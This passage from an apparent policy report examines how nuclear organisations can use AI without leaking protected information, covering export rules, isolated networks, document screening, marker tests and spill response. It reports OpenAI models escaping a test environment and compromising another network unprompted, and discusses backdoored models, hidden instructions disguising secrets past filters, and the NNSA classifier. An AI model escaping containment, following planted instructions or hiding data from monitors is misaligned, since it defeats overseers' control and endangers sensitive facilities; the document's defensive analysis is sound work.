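An encryption exemption would be of little use for AI anyway, because the provider's computers must decrypt text for a model to read it. That breaks the condition that the text stay encrypted from sender to recipient. The exemption might cover a backup copy of a document library stored in Ireland, but not a model running in an Irish data centre to answer questions about the documents.

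### Could fine-tuned weights be controlled?

Part 810 covers technical data "required for" building or using reactors and other listed equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations defines technical data broadly, to include models, algorithms and computer codes. The word "models" is weak evidence that Part 810 covers AI models, though there are better arguments that it does. The word appears in a list with blueprints and diagrams, and the drafters were surely not thinking of neural networks.

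Weights might be controlled because of what they contain. A company can't avoid Part 810 by compressing a drawing into an unreadable file and giving a foreign customer the program that opens it. A fine-tuned model's weights look much like that file if the model can reproduce a controlled fuel specification when asked, but not if fine-tuning has taught it only the house style for safety reports. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which of these has happened.

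AI models might also be controlled because of what they can do. The Department of Energy's *Introduction to 10 CFR Part 810* (2019) lists computer codes as technical data, alongside drawings and manuals. A program that calculates how a reactor core behaves can therefore be controlled even if it contains no drawings. A model that had learned to do the same calculation from a vendor's private test results would be hard to distinguish from such a program.

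The Energy Department's 2016 guidance rejects any percentage threshold, so a company can't avoid control by showing that controlled records made up only 1% of the training set. The department decides each case on its facts, including who will receive the technology and how much it matters to producing weapons-usable and other special nuclear material. These points together make it likely that some fine-tuned weights are already controlled, though this is an inference. In January 2025 the Commerce Department explicitly added the weights of the most powerful closed AI models to its export control list, but it announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The Energy Department has done nothing comparable for Part 810.

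A model's answers can raise the same problem even if the vendor keeps the weights in-house. The Department of Energy warns consultants that teaching a foreign client to interpret test results may be controlled assistance, even if the client already has the manuals. If a vendor's chatbot guided an Indian utility through a reactor test, the vendor would seem to be exporting the same kind of assistance.

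The department does not accept information found only through search engines or Wikipedia as public for this purpose, so a vendor may need to do more than claim that its chatbot knew only public information. A retrieval tool can cite the published NRC document that a figure came from, which a model answering from its weights usually can't do.

In August 2026 the Department of Energy still listed no guidance on AI among its Part 810 documents. Companies can ask its nonproliferation office whether an activity is controlled, and normally get a reply within 30 days. Only a written interpretation by the department's General Counsel is binding, unless the Secretary of Energy authorises another interpretation. The office may publish requests with the confidential parts removed, so one vendor's question about model weights could clarify the matter for the whole industry.

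### What regulators have written about AI

In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI systems in nuclear applications. They advise developers to build on established safety and security engineering, to consider how serious a failure could be and how far people can rely on the system unsupervised, and to manage the system throughout its life. The principles create no new legal duties and do not specify how to classify model weights or who may read a provider's logs. Regulations from 2003 already require British operators to protect Sensitive Nuclear Information, whatever software they use.

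A month later the NRC published a review of its own regulations and more than 500 guides. It found the existing framework "generally sufficient to accommodate" AI, though some areas needed clarification. The review is evidence that regulators have not ignored AI. But the NRC was assessing whether the rules were flexible enough to let companies use AI, which does not establish whether they prevent leaks from it.

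The regulators' newer work also concerns the use of AI. The NRC is working with French and German organisations on a method for evaluating software that analyses text such as reactor event reports. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the commission's own adoption of AI. In December 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at weapons sites, issued a directive on its own use of generative AI, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026). These documents govern or advise the agencies themselves and do not cover how a reactor vendor should protect its index.

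### The Genesis Mission order

President Trump's executive order of November 2025 requires the Energy Department to run the Genesis computing platform under the applicable requirements for classification, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity. The department must also set strict procedures for vetting and authorising users. Outside collaborators who use the platform's data, models or computers must comply with classification and export-control law.

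The order binds the department and other federal agencies. It applies to companies and universities through the terms of their access to the platform. A reactor vendor that uses AI on its own computers has no duties under it. The order gives no rule for deciding when a model has become classified or export-controlled, but it does name models alongside datasets, which implies that access to a model may need the same control as access to documents. The department still has to write working rules for this, and the weapons laboratories could use them as a precedent for fine-tuning.

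### International guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can advise a country on nuclear secrecy but can't impose rules on its companies. The agency's 2015 guide *Security of Nuclear Information* recommends that governments identify sensitive information, decide who needs it and protect it from creation to destruction. Its computer security guidance, updated in 2021, recommends dividing a facility's systems into zones and giving the most important ones the strongest protection. A plant could apply both to an AI system by treating its index, weights and logs as sensitive information in their own right.

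The agency's work specifically on AI has mostly promoted the use of AI. A 2022 report described applications in areas such as medicine, fusion and safeguards inspections, and in December 2025 the agency held a symposium in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy. The binding international law is older and much more general. Under the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, member states accept the principle that they should protect information whose disclosure could compromise the security of nuclear material or plants, but each state decides how to do so.

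The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets guidelines for transfers between countries. The Department of Energy describes it as a voluntary group of 48 governments whose controls on specially designed nuclear items extend to software, codes and controlled data. Members apply the guidelines through their own laws, including Part 810 in the United States. A guideline on model weights would help because a company could otherwise move its fine-tuning to a country with looser rules. But the group decides by consensus, and its members include the United States, Russia and China, so agreement is unlikely soon.

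| Document | Who must follow it | Refers to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act on Restricted Data | Anyone under US jurisdiction | No |
| NRC rule on Safeguards Information | Anyone who holds the information | No |
| NRC plant cybersecurity rule | Power reactor licensees | No |
| 10 CFR Part 810 | Anyone under US jurisdiction | No |
| Energy Department guidance on Part 810 | Nobody; it advises | No |
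| US, British and Canadian principles | Nobody; they advise | Yes |
| Genesis Mission order | Federal agencies; partners through access terms | Yes |
| Amended physical protection convention | Member states | No |
| IAEA guide on nuclear information | Nobody, unless a state adopts it | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | Nobody by law; members apply them through national rules | Not by name |

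### A ban, or permission with conditions?

The AI Now Institute argues for banning generative AI from nuclear permitting on grounds of accuracy, not secrecy. It cites research on language models' invented answers and their tendency to state scientific conclusions more broadly than the evidence allows. A ban would also help somewhat with secrecy, because it would keep applicants' design data out of AI drafting tools and, if it covered the regulator, out of the NRC's AI review tools.

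A ban on AI in nuclear permitting would miss the deployments that matter most for secrecy. Diablo Canyon could keep using AI to search its plant records, and Los Alamos could keep using o3 for weapons research, because neither use involves permitting. A ban also wouldn't stop an engineer with a deadline from privately using a public chatbot. An approved tool would at least let the employer monitor its use and give the engineer less reason to go elsewhere.

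The argument for permitting AI tools is mostly that they save time. A quick draft like the one Gordian produced for the Department of Energy saves less time than it seems to, because experts still have to find its errors. That demonstration also used only open documents, so it did not test whether the tool could protect secret information. Verma and Williams suggest an observatory to track how the nuclear sector uses AI. This would help regulators learn of problems, but it would not by itself protect any document.

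Existing rules already exclude most commercial AI services from handling Restricted Data and Safeguards Information. A general ban would therefore mainly affect proprietary and Part 810 data, where a leak would usually help a competitor more than a weapons programme, with enrichment data the main exception. The government could instead forbid applicants for enrichment plants to use AI services outside their own computers. This would cover the most dangerous licensing data and still let a reactor vendor use AI to draft a chapter on cooling pumps.

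## What protections would be needed, and what would each one stop?

An enrichment company that keeps its AI tools on its own computers still has to decide who may use them, whether to train a model on its records, and what engineers may take away. The right choices depend mostly on the class of the information, so a company should sort its documents by class before it picks a tool.

### Matching the system to the information

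The table gives a reasonable arrangement for each class. In places it is stricter than the law. For example, the law doesn't forbid training a model on protected reports.

| Class | Where the model may run | Training or retrieval | Users and administrators | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Any reputable service | Either | Anyone | Anything |
| Proprietary design information | The owner's computers, or a provider whose contract forbids it to keep data | Retrieval; training only on one owner's records | The owner's project staff; administrators under contract | Drafts that a project engineer has read |
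| Controlled nuclear technology | American computers run by people entitled to see it; for enrichment and reprocessing, the company's own isolated network | Retrieval | US citizens, permanent residents and authorised foreign staff | Drafts, to recipients whom Part 810 permits |
| Safeguards Information | A stand-alone computer | Retrieval, if AI is worth using at all | Security staff with a need to know | Only what the rule's approved channels can carry |
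| Restricted Data | An approved classified network | Retrieval; if training is unavoidable, a separate model for each programme | Cleared staff with a need to know | Only what a classification officer has reviewed |

The questions can be revealing even when the documents are public, as with NIVA, so engineers should ask them only on a service that the plant would trust with its maintenance records.

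The owner of proprietary data bears most of the loss from a leak, so it can reasonably accept some risk in return for a better model. A regulator or supplier that holds several companies' secrets shouldn't accept that risk on their behalf, and it needs a separate index for each owner.

Fine-tuning makes most sense when a task needs a skill that the documents demonstrate, such as writing input files for an unusual simulation program. Staff can often write the training examples with invented dimensions instead of real ones. If the task only needs facts from the documents, retrieval is enough. Differential privacy helps little with the few hundred reports that a typical project has.

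Anwar and colleagues trained a model in-house, but it could process fewer than 200 words at a time. A model like that is rarely a practical alternative to importing someone else's weights.

Safeguards Information is awkward to use with even a small AI assistant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a computer that handles it must either sit inside an approved, lockable container or start from a removable drive that also holds its programs, and staff must lock that drive away after use. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and would fit on such a drive. A rack of processors running a large model would need an approved container or the NRC's specific permission. A plant has far fewer security documents than engineering records, and few people are allowed to read them, so most plants would do better to keep their security documents away from AI.

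Organisations also need a rule for classifying a model's answers. *AI Data Security* (2025) is guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency (unrelated to the NNSA), and its American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners. It recommends generally classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. With retrieval, the input is the few passages in the model's context, so software can label each answer with the highest classification among them. With a fine-tuned model, it is more cautious to give every answer the classification of the most sensitive training record.

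Information can be more sensitive when compiled than its separate parts are, so staff should treat the label as the minimum level of protection. Someone who knows the Safeguards Information rule should also check any answer about a plant's vital equipment before anyone passes it on.

### Building an isolated network

Running a model on an isolated network stops it from using the internet to send out what it reads, even if it contains a backdoor or follows a hidden instruction. How well isolation works depends on how staff move weights, documents and answers on and off the network.

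To replace an old model, a laboratory's staff would download the new weights to a computer outside the network and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash matches the developer's and the developer's digital signature is valid, nobody has altered the file in transit. Staff would then scan the file for hidden programs and test the model with harmless documents on a quarantined machine.

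Official advice now covers most of these steps. In March 2026 cyber security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, updated and co-signed Australian guidelines on AI supply chains. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the additions include quarantining and testing AI data before fully adopting it. For models, the guidelines recommend hashes, signatures, safer file formats and a register of verified versions, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

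These checks can't rule out a backdoor that was in the developer's original file. The NSA suggests that buyers ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but that wouldn't cover poisoned data the developer never noticed. Testers also can't try every possible trigger, because three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be combined in 125 trillion ways.

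The approved file then enters through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source at the outer end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the inner end. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, lists diodes and content filters among the common technologies for joining networks of different sensitivity. A compromised model can't send anything back through the diode. The receiving computer also can't confirm to the sender that a file arrived intact, so engineers add error-correcting data or send the file more than once.

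Commercial software often sends usage records and crash reports to its vendor. An isolated network blocks these messages, but a support engineer may ask staff to copy a log onto a drive to help trace a fault, and the log may contain whole questions and answers. Staff should instead reproduce the fault with invented documents and send the vendor the resulting log. They should also destroy failed disks on site, even if the manufacturer expects them back under warranty.

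Getting results out is the slowest part. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) requires a trusted reviewer to approve and digitally sign anything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. Before a file leaves, staff validate the signature, check for protective markings and keywords, and quarantine any file that fails until someone has reviewed it. They must also log every transfer and check the whole log at least monthly.

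The guidelines allow a security chief to authorise either a person or a system as the trusted reviewer. Relying on software alone to check a model's writing would be risky, because a hidden instruction could make the model disguise a secret so that the software passes it. But people can't keep up with a model's output. If a team's assistant produces 500 pages a day and a reviewer reads 30 pages an hour, one day's output takes nearly 17 hours to check. Scientists should therefore export only finished results, preferably as plain text, since an office document can contain comments and earlier drafts that the reviewer doesn't see.

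### Where isolation fails

Isolation offers little protection against people who already have access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network and carried them out on a disc. An insider with an AI assistant could instead ask it which documents matter and take away a short summary.

Blocking removable drives, requiring two people for large copies, and limiting searches would all make bulk theft harder. If the assistant gives each user at most 200 passages an hour, one user would need nearly three years to copy an index of five million passages. But an insider who knew what to ask for could still get the 100 most valuable passages in half an hour, and no protection can stop a person from remembering an answer.

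Malicious software can also come in with an ordinary transfer. In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, described how an infected flash drive in a military laptop in the Middle East compromised classified networks in 2008. The Stuxnet program, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably arrived on a removable drive too. A diode that only lets data in would not have kept either program out, but it could have stopped stolen data from leaving by the same route.

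At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI had made classified networks much easier to break into. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The hearing was about innovation and affordability. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute, so nobody testified for the agencies involved in the test.

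The Associated Press published a more cautious account later that month, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An unnamed American official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that it had found certain flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

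Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

Warner and the official agree that Mythos worked quickly, but only Warner described an actual break-in. Neither said where the testers started, though they probably already had some access to the networks. If so, the test would be weak evidence that an outsider could cross a well-built boundary. It is better evidence of what could happen after an infected transfer or with an insider's help, because an attacker with such a model might find the next flaw before anyone noticed the first.

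In September 2026 the NSA advised organisations facing AI-assisted attacks to list the equipment on their networks, require more than a password at login and install security updates (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*). Installing updates is slower on an isolated network because each one has to go through the import checks. An isolated laboratory therefore needs a faster import procedure for urgent updates, with staff on call to run it.

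An AI agent inside the network may also do things that nobody asked for. A letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) in August describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and compromised another organisation's network without instructions to do so. A physical gap would make that kind of escape much harder, but an agent could still move one weapons programme's files into another programme's folder. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued guidance that includes transfers to unauthorised internal systems among the incidents to prepare for. Guidance on agents that the NSA (2026) announced in April recommends limiting their privileges, monitoring them and keeping a human in the loop, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*.

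### Screening a million documents

Most utilities will put their engineering assistants on ordinary office networks, where the main task is to keep protected documents out. Suppose a utility wants to load a million documents, 3% of which contain information that must not be on that network. Its screening tool catches 99% of the protected documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Protected | Harmless | Total |
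|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 29,700 | 9,700 | 39,400 |
| Admitted | 300 | 960,300 | 960,600 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 300 protected documents that get through could include the plant's security plan. At two minutes each, the flagged documents would take one reviewer about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly release 1% of the protected documents they see, another 297 enter the index, which almost doubles the number admitted.

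A second tool helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it catches 90% of the protected documents that the first one missed, 30 still get through. But if both tools look for page markings, an old, unmarked scanned drawing will get past both. The second tool would also add about 9,600 false alarms if its false alarm rate were the same as the first tool's.

The utility would gain more by choosing its sources carefully. Suppose it leaves out the security department's folders and a few others, and this removes 95% of the protected documents before screening begins. The number that the tool then misses is

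1,000,000 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.99) = 15.

That is a twentieth of the original number, with the same tool. Permission checks at each search can then limit who sees those 15 documents, and restrictions on the assistant's tools can limit where their contents go. These layers work well together because they fail for different reasons. An unmarked drawing that the screening tool misses may still be in a folder that most employees can't open.

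Checking a sample of the admitted documents is a poor way to find out whether screening worked. In the original example, about one admitted document in 3,200 is protected, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 73% chance of containing no protected documents. Reviewers would need to read about 9,600 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Planting marker documents

A cheaper test is to plant invented documents, called markers, that the tool should catch. Each marker contains a detail found nowhere else, such as a made-up part number for a fictional valve. If the utility adds 1,000 markers to the million documents and 10 get through, the tool probably misses between 0.5% and 1.8% of documents like them. The markers should include difficult cases, such as scans, spreadsheets and pages without markings, or the test will underestimate how often the tool misses documents.

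Markers can test later stages too. A tester logs in as someone who isn't allowed to open a marker and asks the assistant about the valve. If the part number appears in the answer, the permission check has failed. Staff can also search outgoing traffic for the number, but they would miss it if a model had disguised it, as in the punctuation experiment by Fairoze and colleagues.

For a fine-tuned model, Carlini and colleagues proposed a more sensitive test in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted a random number in the training data, then ranked every possible number by the probability that the model gave it. If there are *R* possible numbers, the planted number's exposure is

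log₂ *R* − log₂(rank).

A five-digit part number has 100,000 possible values. If the model ranks the planted number first, its exposure is the maximum, 16.6, and an attacker who could see the probabilities would find it immediately. If the planted number ranks in the middle of the list, its exposure is 1, about what chance would produce. This test can reveal memorisation before the model writes the number in an answer. Staff should repeat it for each new version, with some markers planted once and others several times, because real design values often appear more than once.

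In a nuclear plant, an invented pressure limit used as a marker could end up in a real calculation. The fictional equipment therefore needs a name that no engineer would ask about, and staff should remove the markers when the test ends. If no markers leak during the test, that shows only that the attacks the testers tried didn't work.

Between tests, the organisation has to watch how people and agents use the system. The monthly check of transfer logs in the Australian guidelines is too slow for an agent that can copy thousands of passages in minutes, so software should stop unusual activity automatically. The logs should record who asked and which passages the search returned. Logs that identify each passage by number, without its text, are less useful to a thief.

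### What the nuclear classifier can detect

Filters can also examine conversations with a model. The best-known nuclear example is the classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA and announced in 2025. NNSA staff probed Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the results matched the expected labels.

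The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

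The false alarm rate matters much more in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics come with 100 harmful ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and 95 harmful ones. Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, including conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

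This does not show that the classifier can recognise classified text. The NNSA wrote its list at a level it could share with Anthropic's staff, so the classifier presumably has no classified facts to compare with a conversation. It checks whether the conversation looks like an attempt to develop a weapon. It might therefore flag a student's clumsy question about bombs that contains nothing secret, and miss a table of alloy measurements that is Restricted Data but looks like ordinary metallurgy. It would probably also miss a guard rota or a proprietary fuel report, since it has to allow ordinary discussion of nuclear energy.

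An organisation could filter a model's answers by calculating hashes for short runs of words in its protected documents and blocking any answer that contained a match. This would catch copied sentences but miss a paraphrase, a translation or a number on its own. The list of hashes would also need protection, because if it included the hash of a three-digit design value, anyone who stole the list could find the value by hashing all 1,000 possibilities.

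### Responding to a spill

Suppose an engineer finds a page of a guard schedule in the office assistant's answers on 20 June, and the page entered the index on 3 March. Security staff should first block access to the affected index and stop any scheduled training, exports and deletions. Erasing everything at once could destroy the evidence of who read the page, so they should copy that evidence to a computer approved for Safeguards Information.

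The utility then has to find every copy of the page. The original file may be the easiest to deal with. The system may also hold extracted text, passages, embeddings and stored answers, and some search software hides a deleted passage but doesn't erase it until the next clean-up. Conversations and fault logs may quote the page, and engineers may have pasted an answer into a report or sent it to a supplier. If an outside provider processed any of it, the utility should ask at once what the provider kept and who could open it.

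If the utility fine-tuned a model on the indexed documents every week, about fifteen versions may have learned from the page. Staff should quarantine all of these versions, along with any add-on files, unfinished versions saved during training, and other models trained on the versions' answers. The utility can return to a version from before 3 March or retrain without the page, because unlearning is too unreliable to clear the affected weights. The Safeguards Information rule treats a shredded page as destroyed if the pieces are no wider than a quarter inch and mixed with other pages, but there is no comparable standard for weights.

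A register that links each document to the indexes and model versions that used it makes all this much quicker. The NSA recommends tracking data in this way, with signed records that nobody can alter undetected. Without a register, the utility might have to shut down all its AI systems. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly warns that ordinary incident procedures don't deal adequately with AI and that an organisation unable to judge the extent of an incident may suspend more than it needs to.

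Restoring a backup could put the page back into the index. If the utility has encrypted each project's index and backups with a separate key, it can destroy the affected project's key to make them unreadable, then rebuild the index without the page. The NSA lists this method, called cryptographic erasure, alongside overwriting as a way to clear drives. It doesn't work on copies that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere. If the page contains a guard schedule, the plant should also change the patrols on the first day, before it knows whether anyone outside has seen the page.

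### Choosing among the measures

The table combines official advice with the measures discussed above. The NSA guidance covers access controls, encryption, tracking and deletion, and the Australian transfer guidelines cover imports and exports. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026), the March 2026 guidance covers externally sourced models and software and lists data extraction as a risk. The costs are rough judgements that assume the organisation already has competent security staff.

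A utility with a limited budget should start by choosing sources carefully, checking permissions during retrieval, and tightly limiting what the assistant can send out. Together these measures address the most likely leaks and don't require a new network. The utility should also give staff an approved assistant good enough that they have little reason to use a public chatbot. A weapons laboratory needs every measure in the table.

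| Measure | Leak it addresses | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and screening documents | Protected files in the wrong system | Moderate: reviewers' time | Unmarked files; reviewers' mistakes |
| Retrieval in place of training | Extraction from weights | Low | Theft of the index, which holds full text |
| Permission checks at each search | Answers that reach colleagues with no need to know | Moderate: someone must keep permissions current | Wrong permissions; disloyal staff who have access |
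| Limits on tools and destinations | Prompt injection; runaway agents | Low to moderate: some tasks stop working | Approved services that pass data on |
| No-retention contracts and customer-held encryption keys | Copies in a provider's logs and storage | Moderate | Text is readable while the model processes it |
| An approved assistant that staff like | Protected text in public chatbots | Moderate | Staff who still prefer the public one |
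| Hashes, signatures and quarantine for imports | Tampered weights and software | Low | Backdoors in the developer's original file |
| Isolated network | Remote attackers; access by vendors | High: hardware, staff and older models | Insiders; infected transfers; slow updates |
| Reviewed export | Secrets in answers and reports | High: trained reviewers | Disguised data; tired reviewers |
| Query logs and automatic limits | Bulk copying by insiders or agents | Moderate | Small, well-chosen thefts |
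| Marker documents | Undetected faults in the other measures | Low | Faults that no test looks for |
| Register of documents and model versions | Forgotten copies after a spill | Low at the start, high if added later | Anything that someone has already read or copied |
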